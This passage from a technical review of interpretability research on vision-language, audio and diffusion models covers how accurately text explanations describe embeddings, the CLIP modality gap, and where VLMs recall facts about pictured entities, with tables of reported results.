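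The training data consists of 500,000 generated pictures and about 2.5 million questions and answers that a VLM wrote about them. Some questions are about content that the prompt specifies. If the prompt mentions a person repairing a bicycle, a question could be "What is the person repairing?" Others are about details that the prompt leaves open. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question was about the letter's colour, which was dark green. The second kind matters more for the objection about privileged information, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

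The main baseline was an 11-billion-parameter VLM that answered the same questions from the diffusion model's best guess at that step of what the finished picture would be. Two other baselines were the oracle without embeddings and the oracle with embeddings from a different picture. The table gives accuracy at step 6 for 3,000 questions of each kind, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge.

| Method | Content from the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
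|---|---|---|
| Oracle without embeddings | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with another picture's embeddings | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| VLM with the intermediate picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The baselines show that lucky guesses account for more than half of the oracle's score on details not in the prompt. The remaining 29 to 31 percentage points are good evidence that the oracle reads information about the individual picture. The oracle also beat the VLM on these details at every step tested, even when the VLM received both the prompt and the intermediate picture. This comparison is less convincing because the oracle was trained on millions of similar questions, while the VLM was a general model not trained to interpret intermediate pictures.

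Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 categories to see when different properties become readable. After step 6, accuracy improved little on object position, lighting and camera angle, which suggests that these are determined early. It improved considerably on textures, clothing and colours. The number of objects became much easier to read between steps 13 and 21, while colours and materials improved most before step 13. Each step has its own oracle, so some of these differences could come from the oracles. The researchers also note that a wrong answer could mean either that the information is missing or that the oracle fails to extract it.

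Dahary and colleagues published related results in October 2026. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, the Dahary group read the embeddings at the positions of the prompt's words instead of the image patches, and found that at early steps these too contain much information about the finished picture. The Dahary group asked only about pictures of a single person.

Yamamoto and colleagues used the oracle to control the pictures, since gradients can pass from its answer back into the diffusion model. They trained a small set of added weights so that the oracle would give a chosen answer, such as "pencil" when asked what medium the picture was made in. At the strictest limit on how much a picture could change overall, 41% of the pictures gained the desired property, compared with 17% for an existing method and 16% when the VLM replaced the oracle. The oracle's answers must therefore depend partly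 on directions that the diffusion model uses to form the picture.

### From an answer to a component

The same gradients can rank the parts of the diffusion model by their effect on an answer. Other researchers have located objects and styles in diffusion models through causal tests, but with an oracle, a question in ordinary language specifies what to look for. The researchers generate two pictures, A and B, from the same noise and from prompts that differ in one property, such as a red or a blue door. They measure the oracle's preference for one answer as

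M = log P(answer A | embeddings) − log P(answer B | embeddings)

and give every component a score:

score = (component's output in run A − its output in run B) · (average gradient of M with respect to that output)

A high score means that changing the component's output from its value in B to its value in A should move the oracle's answer from B towards A. The gradient is an average over 32 points between the two inputs, because a gradient at a single point can be misleading.

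To test the ranking, they replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components in one run with those from the other run at every step. They counted a replacement as successful if the finished picture had the other picture's property. The table shows the success rate for five properties, with 16 pairs of pictures for each. The researchers count 1,375 components in the model, treating each head's contributions from text and from image patches separately.

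| Components chosen by | 4 replaced | 8 replaced | 16 replaced | 32 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 56% | 65% | 81% | 86% |
| VLM with the intermediate picture | 33% | 39% | 59% | 60% |
| Random choice | 8% | 9% | 9% | 13% |

Replacing fewer than 3% of the components was usually enough to change the property. The advantage over the VLM came mostly from artistic style and wetness. For door colour and the picture's main subject, the VLM's choices worked almost as well.

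Some of these components affect pictures in general. MLPs in the early layers, especially the first, scored highly for every property. To check for components specific to one property, the researchers trained added weights on only the top eight for that property. This produced the desired change in 34% of pictures, compared with 17% for the top eight components of a different property and 8% for random ones. The difference was clear for turning a photograph into an oil painting (60%, 28% and 19%) but small for making something wet (12%, 7% and 4%).

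The replacement test is a form of activation patching, so it shows that the components carry the property to the picture, but not that their weights store what a watercolour looks like. The two prompts differ in the word for the style, and a head could get a high score just by passing on information from that word. Consistent with this, attention to the prompt's words accounted for a larger share of the scores at step 6 than at later steps. The experiments also cover only one diffusion model, and language models judged all the pictures, with no people checking their judgments.

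## How accurate the explanations are for images, sound and video

A text explanation can be right about a picture but wrong about the embedding, or the other way round. Suppose a model mistakes a clock tower for a lighthouse. If the visual tokens covering the tower represent a lighthouse, "lighthouse" is the correct explanation, although a person comparing it with the photograph would mark it as an error. Nobody has an independent record of what an embedding represents, so most tests compare explanations with the picture instead. This works only when the model interprets the picture correctly.

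### The modality gap

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two completely separate regions of their shared space, as *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed. Researchers often measure this modality gap as the distance between two averages:

gap = ‖average image vector − average text vector‖

A gap between pictures and captions can remain after training because CLIP only has to score a picture's own caption higher than other captions, even if that caption isn't close to the picture.

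A made-up example shows how this affects explanations. The first number in each vector separates pictures from texts, the second stands for clocks and the third for beaches. A photograph of a clock has the vector (4, 1, 0), and a photograph of a beach has (4, 0, 1). The table compares the clock photograph with three texts, before and after centring (subtracting the average image vector or text vector, as SpLiCE does).

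| Text | Vector | Cosine similarity | Centred vector | Cosine similarity after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clock | (0, 2, 0) | 0.24 | (−0.33, 1, −1) | 0.97 |
| beach | (0, 0, 2) | 0.00 | (−0.33, −1, 1) | −0.97 |
| photo | (1, 1, 1) | 0.70 | (0.67, 0, 0) | 0.00 |

Before centring, "photo" is the nearest text to both the clock photograph and the beach photograph, because its vector lies closest to the region of the pictures. The ranking of the other two texts is still informative, since "clock" scores higher than "beach" for the clock photograph and lower for the beach photograph. Centring removes what all pictures have in common from the clock photograph's vector, leaving (0, 0.5, −0.5), and "clock" becomes the nearest text.

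A vector that is the nearest neighbour of too many others, like "photo" here, is called a hub. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) links hubs to cases where reducing the gap does not improve CLIP's predictions.

Centring works in the example because the gap is the same for every picture, but in real models part of the gap varies. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that some features respond only to images and represent things like poor cropping, which captions rarely mention. Moving the average image vector and the average text vector to the same point left the two groups of vectors separate and made retrieval worse. Removing the image-only and text-only features closed the gap without making retrieval worse. The researchers prove that removing these features can't change the ranking of texts if the information specific to images or texts is at right angles to the shared information.

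Another option is to learn an alignment. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) multiplied CLIP's text vectors by a trained matrix, which narrowed the gap on three datasets and widened it slightly on a fourth. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) trained a new model, AlignCLIP, with a much smaller gap. In one example, CLIP scored a wrong caption above the right one, while AlignCLIP scored the right one higher. But training a new model doesn't help to explain the original CLIP.

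A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better explanations either. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, while classification accuracy rose and fell. *Mind the Gap* found that widening the gap could improve classification. Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. *Mind the Gap* traced it partly to the encoders' random starting weights, which place images and texts in different regions before training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites later experiments in which neither the starting weights nor differences in the data explained it.

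### What the candidate list leaves out

Even a perfectly aligned lens can only return descriptions from its list. About 45% to 50% of the words LatentLens returned were nouns. Colour words made up 5% to 6% in early layers and about 3% in late ones, and words for shapes and textures made up less than 1%. Krojer and colleagues warn that the high share of nouns may come from Visual Genome, whose descriptions emphasise objects over actions and relations. The low share of shape words is therefore weak evidence that visual tokens lack information about shape. Decoder-as-a-Probe named the shape correctly in more than half of cases when a question asked for it.

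Lists of single tokens can also mislead. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh et al., 2025) points out that the logit lens can't easily combine tokens into longer concepts. One model's vocabulary splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", so a correct match for a bell tower could appear as "elf" and be mistaken for a mythical creature. LatentLens avoids this by joining the matching token with its neighbours in the sentence.

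A very short list of candidates can make a lens look more accurate than it is. If the only candidates are eight languages, the lens returns one of them even when the embedding contains nothing about language, and it will be right by chance about one time in eight.

V-LENS, the method in *The Elephant in the Question*, uses the model's own image generation to turn embeddings into pictures, so it needs no list of words. A person still has to interpret the picture, and the generator may add details that the embedding doesn't specify.

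### Common words and punctuation

The logit lens decodes many visual tokens as "a", "in" or a comma. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a few directions that visual tokens share with text in general. The paper identifies these directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which token embeddings from captions vary most. The top directions were nearly the same for different caption datasets, so they probably don't represent particular content.

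The researchers then removed the top directions k₁, k₂ and so on from each visual token v, where m is the average text embedding:

new v = v − sum over i of ((v − m) · kᵢ) · kᵢ

If m is (0, 0) and the only direction to remove is (1, 0), the token (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). The 2 was already in the token, but the 5 dominated the readout.

After the removal, the logit lens returned "doorway" instead of "a", "refrigerator" instead of "by" and "man" instead of "in". Saini and colleagues show eleven patches from four pictures, and the lens returned an ordinary content word for all but one. They don't give a success rate for a random sample, so we know the method can recover object words but not how often it does.

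In a broader test, a linear probe at every layer recognised 80 categories of objects more accurately after the removal. Removing directions can't add information to an embedding, so the information about objects must already have been there, in a form that the probe used less well. The removal also reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object, from 35% to 30% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53% to 46% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although LLaVA also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present.

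Saini and colleagues conclude that training pushes visual embeddings too close to text, which obscures visual detail. But the logit lens may be part of the problem, because it can return a likely next token, which is often an article or a comma. LatentLens returned content words for most visual tokens without removing anything. A patch may therefore contain plenty of visual information even when the logit lens returns "a" for it.

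### One patch, the whole picture or nothing

A description of a patch can also be wrong because the patch's embedding doesn't represent that patch. Register tokens are the best-known example, but Fan and colleagues dispute that these tokens carry information about the whole picture. They averaged the register tokens within each of 1,000 pictures and found that the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between pictures. The nearest vocabulary entry was "igh", a meaningless fragment. Removing the tokens barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score, which was 52.7 with them and 52.8 without.

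The benchmark result is stronger evidence than the similarity score, because two long vectors can have a similarity of 0.99 and still differ in small ways that depend on the picture. LLaVA seems to need hardly any of this picture-dependent information for these benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the verbalization lens's "outdoors" reading of a possible register token, which came from a different family of models.

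Ordinary patches can also return words that describe another part of the picture. Of the LatentLens words that the judge accepted, 65% named something visible in the marked region, 19% something related to it and 16% something elsewhere in the picture. The 65% may overstate how often words described the patch itself, because a word also counted as correct if it described a neighbouring patch.

### Objects, attributes, counts and relations

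Researchers have tested explanations of objects far more than explanations of anything else, partly because datasets with labelled objects are easy to find. For example, *Same Attention, Different Truths* applied the logit lens to the regions that a VLM attends to most and found that the lens could correctly decode real objects there.

Attributes and relations are harder because a description has to match them to the right objects. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a picture in which someone's jacket is green but their hair isn't. If a VLM says that the hair is green, the logit lens finds "green" in the picture and classifies the answer as correct.

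To measure this, they applied the lens to VLMs' answers to seven kinds of question, with 250 test questions of each kind. They compared it with the probability the model assigned to its own answer and with their own method, ContextualLens, which averages the embeddings of the answer's tokens at a middle layer and finds the patch most similar to that average. The table shows how well each method separated right from wrong answers in Qwen2-VL-7B, measured by mean average precision. The chance level differs between rows.

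| Question about | Chance | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Comparison | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Spatial relation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Count | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Printed text | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Action | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Environment | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

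The logit lens was close to chance for attributes, comparisons and spatial relations, and a second VLM gave similar results. ContextualLens did better, probably because the model has already connected words such as "green" and "hair" by the time it writes the answer. But the answer's embeddings may also reflect the model's uncertainty, so a high score doesn't show that any patch represents the relation.

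*GLSim* (2025) found the logit lens more useful. It scored methods on how well they detected wrong attributes and relations in free-form text from VLMs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the logit lens scored 74 on attributes and 69 on relations, while the model's output probability scored 59 and 57. One possible reason for the difference is that a wrong colour in a free description often appears nowhere in the picture, and the logit lens can detect that absence. Relations were harder than attributes in all three models tested. *GLSim* also notes that comprehensive benchmarks for these errors don't exist yet.

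CLIP has a related weakness in that it behaves like a bag of words when it compares a picture with a text. The result depends on which words fit the picture, but little on how those words belong together, so CLIP may hardly distinguish "a red cube and a blue ball" from "a blue cube and a red ball". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* found that the image vectors and the text vectors each contain the information about which attribute belongs to which object. Such a mistake in a CLIP-based explanation may therefore come from the comparison and not from the image vector.

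A single patch can represent several properties at once. Fan and colleagues made 70 pictures in which one object or a short piece of text fitted exactly into one patch, and questioned a VLM about them. For five of the six objects the model recognised, it also gave the right colour and number. A one-word explanation of such a patch would leave out most of what the model can get from it. When an object and its background had different colours, the model often named the background's colour.

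The accuracy of explanations of printed text depends on the encoder and on how the vocabulary splits words. The VLM in Fan and colleagues' test could read "Jack" in a single patch but had trouble with strings such as "gb" that its vocabulary splits into several tokens. LatentLens often returned the exact printed word when the image encoder was CLIP, but it returned generic words such as "screenshot" with DINOv2, which was trained only on images.

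There is very little evidence on how accurate the explanations are for the abstract ideas that Lin and colleagues asked about, such as physical laws. The main evaluations of LatentLens, the verbalization lens and Decoder-as-a-Probe did not cover them. The judge for LatentLens had a category for abstract words, but the most common words in it were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop". A test of ideas like physical laws would have to check, for instance, whether the embeddings for a leaning stack of blocks represent that it is about to fall.

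### Speech and other sounds

Many audio-language models work much like VLMs. An encoder turns sound into vectors, and an adapter converts these into a format that a language model can process. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) matched the converted vectors to the nearest tokens in the language model's vocabulary. Depending on the model and the language, these tokens accounted for up to half of the spoken words, counting tokens that were translations or only resembled the sound. For the French sentence "il est mort à osaka mardi", the tokens included "him", "die" and "Sunday". "Mardi" means Tuesday, so the last token was a day of the week, but the wrong one.

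The logit lens can also describe the wrong moment in speech. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applied the lens to a model listening to a user. After the user said "explain their pros and" but before they said "cons", the lens returned "con" and "cons". This is the same error as "potato" for a picture of the word "couch", but it is harder to notice because the user often says the predicted word a moment later. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) deals with this by combining the logit lens with LatentLens and with probes, trained on 5 million positions in recorded speech, that test for the current and the next word.

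In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on properties of a sound other than its words. They gave three models 500 recordings for each of four properties, together with text such as "The speaker's gender is". They applied the logit lens to the last word of this text at every layer and checked whether the right label had a higher probability than the other labels on a fixed list. The table shows the final-layer results, averaged over three phrasings of the text.

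| | Speaker's gender | Language | Emotion | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 2 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Chance | 50% | 13% | 20% | 11% |
| DeSTA2 | 85% | 92% | 34% | 19% |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 67% | 89% | 43% | 68% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 86% | 90% | 64% | 89% |

At the final layer, the logit lens is identical to the model's own output, so these figures measure how well the models recognise the properties. The lens adds information only about earlier layers. Yang and colleagues summarised these with an average layer number:

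critical layer = sum of (contribution × layer number) / sum of contributions

A layer's contribution is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 1.2 times the chance level. The critical layer was between 24 and 26 for gender and between 29 and 31 for emotion.

Accuracy generally rose from layer to layer for recordings that a model got right, but peaked at some layer and then fell sharply for those it got wrong. Part of this fall is inevitable, because a recording counts as wrong only if the right label doesn't come first at the final layer. However, using embeddings from earlier layers to enrich later ones improved the models' accuracy by a relative 16.3%, which suggests that the earlier layers contained useful information.

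These readings come from a word in the prompt, so they show how the answer forms there rather than what the audio tokens represent. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also used the last position, and found that the logit lens failed completely in Kimi-Audio before layer 19 but was almost always right soon after layer 21. The paper attributes this to the model preparing its next token. Yang and colleagues found that their models retrieved the properties mainly from the audio tokens, so those tokens would be the natural place to test explanations of emotions or animal sounds.

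### Video

Some events in a video can't be identified from a single frame. A patch may show a hand on a door, but you need the frames before and after it to tell whether the door is opening or closing. An explanation could name every object correctly and still get the event wrong, so accuracy on still images is a poor guide to accuracy on video. Lin and colleagues found little work on models that generate video.

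### What each score measures

Scores for different methods are often percentages, but they are rarely comparable, because researchers defined success differently. The table lists what they compared each method's explanations with and what the score can't show.

| Method | Scored against | What the score can't show |
|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | Classification accuracy with only the described part of the heads' outputs | Whether each description is right |
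| SpLiCE | Reconstruction of the image vector, and classification with it | Whether a concept missing from the list is missing from the vector |
| CoX-LMM | CLIP's similarity scores, and human labels for 160 pictures | Whether CLIP makes the same mistakes as the model |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Outlines from a segmentation program, a model judge and human ratings | Whether a feature also responds to other things, more weakly |
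| INViTE | Human labels with bounding boxes | How often descriptions are wrong, because the test left out tokens that matched no label |
| Logit lens and embedding lens | Object labels inside bounding boxes or outlines | Whether a different word, such as "fur" for a dog, is also right |
| LatentLens | A model judge, checked against human labels | Whether the word fits the patch itself, and whether the rest of the sentence is true |
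| Verbalization lens | Outlines of objects | Whether a word outside the outline is right about the whole picture |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | Human labels for objects and attributes | What the tokens contain beyond the answer to the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Reconstruction of the embedding, and a check of claims against the text | Whether a claim about something not in the text is true |
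| Oracle for a diffusion model | Answers written by a VLM, compared by a model judge | Whether the VLM described the picture correctly |
| ContextualLens | Right and wrong answers to questions | What a particular patch represents |
| AudioLens | Dataset labels from a fixed list | What the audio tokens represent |

Of these scores, only reconstruction compares an explanation with the embedding instead of the picture. The others penalise an explanation that correctly reports the model's mistake. But dictionaries with very different concepts can reconstruct embeddings equally well, and so can descriptions that are mostly false. The other scores can reveal false descriptions, but only when someone already knows what the picture or recording contains.

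## Locating facts about people and things shown in images

To find out where a VLM recalls a fact that isn't visible in the picture, such as who designed a clock tower, researchers have mostly changed embeddings and measured the effect on the answer. They have used text explanations much less.

### Two steps from a photograph to a fact

To answer "Who designed this tower?", a VLM has to recognise the tower and then recall its architect. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) calls these steps identification and extraction. The steps apply to any entity, meaning a particular person, place or thing. Text-only models face a similar task with questions like "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?", where they must first work out who the inventor was.

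When a model is shown a photograph of a tower and asked "Who designed this tower?", a wrong answer can have three causes. The model may fail to identify the tower, its weights may not contain the fact of who designed it, or it may identify the tower but fail to retrieve that fact. Researchers can separate these cases by asking the model to name the tower in the photograph, and by asking who designed the tower with its name given in text. If the model answers both correctly but still gets the original question wrong, its weights contain the fact, but it can't retrieve it from the photograph. These tests don't show which weights contain the fact.

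### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 for text-only language models. It requires three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model answers the question normally, and the researcher saves the output of every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the entity's name, so the right answer becomes improbable.
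3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but copies in the clean output of one layer at one position.

The effect of the layer is the amount of probability that the copying restores:

effect = P(answer in the restored run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

In their research talk *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a photograph of the Space Needle. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.92 in the clean run and 0.02 in the corrupted run. If restoring a layer in the corrupted run raises the probability to 0.89, the layer's effect is 0.87, so it matters for the answer. If the probability rises only to 0.04, the effect is 0.02.

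In text-only models, the MLPs of early or middle layers have large effects at the position of the entity's name. Researchers have taken this as evidence that these MLPs store facts about the entity.

### Tracing a question about a picture

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* that the original procedure fails for images. A name usually consists of fewer than five tokens, but LLaVA turns an image into 576. When they added noise to all of the image tokens, even restoring ten layers at a time did not bring back the answer.

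Their version, MultimodalCausalTrace, leaves the photograph unchanged and replaces words in the question. For the photograph of the Space Needle, "Which city is this building located in?" becomes a question about the Taj Mahal. The model can then answer without the picture, and "Seattle" becomes improbable. The restored run works as before.

Basu and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2, a small language model. They collected 9,700 factual questions about pictures and marked the words in each question that refer to the picture, such as "this building" or "this director". In LLaVA-7B, the MLPs of layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects at these words. In Vicuna-7B, the text-only model that LLaVA is built on, the MLPs of layers 4 to 7 had the largest effects for text versions of the same questions. Restoring a single layer was enough in LLaVA, while Vicuna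 required at least five at a time.

The researchers also measured how much information attention moves between positions. In LLaVA's first layer, "this building" received information mainly from about the last 36 visual tokens. The final position received information from "this building" mostly in layers 16 and 17. Questions with an additional condition, such as one asking for a 2006 film by "this director", involved both early and middle layers.

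Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA stores the relevant information in its early MLPs. However, their clean and corrupted runs differ only in the words of the question. The visual tokens come before the question, so they are identical in both runs, and restoring them can't change anything. The method therefore can't detect a layer that recognises the building or recalls facts about it at the visual tokens.

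The early effects have another possible explanation. Restoring an early MLP's output at "this building" may only make the question refer to the pictured building again, rather than to the Taj Mahal. Later layers could then identify the Space Needle and retrieve its city.

### Writing a fact into an early layer

Basu and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the model's weights. An MLP ends with a matrix W that turns an input, called a key, into an output, called a value. Their method, MultEdit, changes this matrix in one early layer:

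1. Record the key k at the last word of "this building".
2. Search for a value z that makes the desired answer highly probable.
3. Choose the new matrix W that minimises ‖Wk − z‖² + λ · ‖W − W_old‖².

The first term makes the matrix turn k into z, and the second keeps it close to the old one. The solution is

W = (λ · W_old + z · kᵀ) · (λ · I + k · kᵀ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Basu and colleagues set λ to 0.01. For a key of length 1, the new output is then about 99% z and 1% the old value, and outputs for inputs at right angles to k don't change at all.

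The researchers edited LLaVA for about 450 questions it had answered wrongly. On average, the probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 when they rephrased the question. For facts about obscure landmarks, the probability reached 0.83. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by about 1.5%.

However, the edit does change the outputs for inputs similar to k. In an early layer, "this building" might have similar keys for two different buildings, so the edit could make the model give the same answer for both. Basu and colleagues checked for side effects only with general questions and questions about film directors, so the small loss of accuracy doesn't rule this out. Edits to middle and late layers also had some success, so the results are weaker evidence of where LLaVA stored the original facts.

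### Naming an entity and showing it

Cohen and colleagues compared how well VLMs answer the same question about an entity when the text names it and when a picture shows it. Their dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos. They counted only entities that the model could name from the picture, so a failure to recognise the entity can't explain the difference. The table gives the accuracy for all entities and for landmarks alone.

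| Model | All, named | All, shown | Landmarks, named | Landmarks, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 27.6% | 50.2% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 37.8% | 21.6% | 48.6% | 25.0% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 37.7% | 20.1% | 45.9% | 25.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 65.6% | 53.4% | 65.5% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 47.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% | 47.4% |

The three smaller LLaVA models lost about 16 to 18 percentage points overall, and 20 to 24 for landmarks. Qwen2-VL lost little. When the question was about someone's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture, which suggests that the model had recognized the person but failed to recall the relative.

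To find out when the entity's identity reaches the answer, Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA to name what each of two pictures showed. At one layer, they replaced all the visual tokens of the first picture with those of the second. If the model then named the second entity, the later layers were still taking the identity from the visual tokens. If it named the first, the identity had already moved to other positions.

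In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer switched from the second entity to the first at around layer 20 of 32. In LLaVA-MORE, it switched at layer 17 with SigLIP and at layer 24 with CLIP. So the models had mostly finished transferring the identity by those layers, although the visual tokens could have contained it much earlier.

A second experiment tested this by freezing the visual tokens' embeddings from an early layer until layer 20, while the other positions continued as usual. When the embeddings were frozen at the input to the language model, LLaVA-MORE still named almost 50% of the entities with SigLIP and over 30% with CLIP. For these entities, the image encoder and projector had already supplied enough information. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing and caught up with the other two at about layer 13.

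Cohen and colleagues suggest that VLMs use so many layers for recognition that few remain for recall. If so, accuracy should fall less for entities that the model can identify early, but it fell slightly more. In LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, accuracy fell by 18.2 points for entities identifiable from the first five layers and by 15.4 points for the others. With SigLIP, the figures were 18.3 and 17.0. Having the identity in the visual tokens early is apparently not enough to reduce the loss, perhaps because the identity still reaches the question's token positions late.

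### Fourteen models compared with their text-only versions

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, extended this explanation and tested it on more models. They started with 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia and discarded those where the VLM misidentified the entity, until they had 1,000 for each model. For VLMs built on a separate language model, they gave the entity's name and the question to the original text-only model. For models that learned from images and text together, they used the same model for both the image and text versions of the question.

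The table shows the accuracy for entities that were named and entities that were shown in pictures. In the last two columns, the models first had to write out what they knew about the entity and, for pictures, also what they saw.

| Model | Named | Shown | Named, with reasoning | Shown, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 41% | 24% | 45% | 30% |
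| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36% | 31% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 71% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
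| Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse when they had only the picture. The losses were largest in the LLaVA models. With 1,000 questions per model, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

### Which layers the models rely on

Venhoff and colleagues then studied three LLaVA models with large losses, along with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or nothing. To find the layers that matter, they added enough noise to the entity's name or to the visual tokens to change the answer without making the output meaningless. They then scored each MLP and attention layer at every position with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching a layer by multiplying the change in its output by a gradient. Yamamoto and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to rank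 a diffusion model's components.

When the question named the entity, every language model relied on the early layers at the name's position and the middle and late layers at the final position. When a picture showed the entity, Gemma and Qwen relied on the early layers at the visual tokens' positions and the middle and late layers at the final position. The LLaVA models relied only on the middle and late layers at the final position.

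This seems to conflict with Basu and colleagues, who found that early MLPs matter in LLaVA. But they changed the words of the question, while Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the visual tokens. Early layers could matter for working out that "this building" refers to the picture but contribute little to recalling facts from the picture.

### When the entity becomes readable

To find out how early the models recognise an entity, Venhoff and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell 50 ImageNet categories apart. They used 2,500 pictures, each with a question about the entity shown. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma and Qwen, the probes were accurate at every layer.

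The probes received the average embedding over the question's positions, not the visual tokens, so they show when the identity becomes readable in the question. It could have been readable in the visual tokens much earlier. That possibility fits the freezing experiment and LatentLens, which found meaningful words for most visual tokens at the input to the language model. The categories were also general, so the experiment doesn't show when a particular clock tower becomes distinguishable from others.

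### Why late recognition misses the early layers

Every layer has its own weights and processes each position only once. Suppose the MLPs in layers 1 to 6 link the tower's name to its architect. If someone types the name, these layers process it and add facts about the tower to its embedding. Later attention heads can then move the architect's name to the final position.

With a photograph, the same MLPs receive visual tokens instead. If a representation of the tower that they can use doesn't form until layer 18, these MLPs have already run. The later layers may encode which tower it is, but they can't send that information back to layer 3.

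Writing out the tower's name gets around this because the name re-enters the model as text and passes through all the layers. This could explain why reasoning closed most or all of the gap in the Pixtral models. Reasoning didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose responses often became less structured.

Visual tokens could fail to activate the early MLPs even if they encode the tower's identity from the beginning. Venhoff and colleagues found that the projector's outputs in the LLaVA models were nearly at right angles to the language model's word embeddings, with average similarities of about 0.06 to 0.08. LatentLens found that visual tokens resemble text representations from the middle layers. An early MLP that learned to respond to names in their early form might not respond to such tokens. The problem would then be the tokens' format rather than when the entity is recognized, which would also explain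 why entities that Cohen and colleagues could identify early had no advantage.

### Patching in the missing MLP outputs

If the LLaVA models fail because their early MLPs don't recall the fact, replacing those MLPs' outputs with ones from the text-only version should help. For each of the three models, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that the text-only version answered correctly and the VLM answered wrongly. They ran the text-only version with the entity's name, saved its early MLP outputs at the name's position, and copied them into the same layers of the VLM.

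The VLM has no position for the name, so the researchers had to choose where to put the outputs. They used gradients to find the position where the patch should most increase the probability of the text-only model's answer. They compared the results with two controls. One put the same outputs at a random position. The other, called back-patching, copied the visual tokens' own embeddings from later layers into earlier ones, so that those layers processed them again.

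| Method | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| MLP outputs at the chosen position | 35% |
| MLP outputs at a random position | 16% |
| Back-patching | 13% |

The results suggest that the early MLP outputs contain something the VLM lacks. But the method used the correct answer to choose the position, while the random control did not. Venhoff and colleagues also reported the best of several ranges of layers. The patch may have supplied the architect, or identified the tower clearly enough for other layers to recall the architect. About two thirds of the wrong answers remained after patching, so the errors may have other causes. Fine-tuning had also changed the language models inside LLaVA, which could make the copied outputs less effective.

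Venhoff and colleagues think Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL avoid the problem because of their training. Gemma trained on images and text from the beginning, and Qwen trained on over four trillion tokens of multimodal data. Both could have learned to produce visual tokens that the early MLPs can use. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation by training versions of the same model on small and large amounts of image data.

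### A readout of the model settling on an answer

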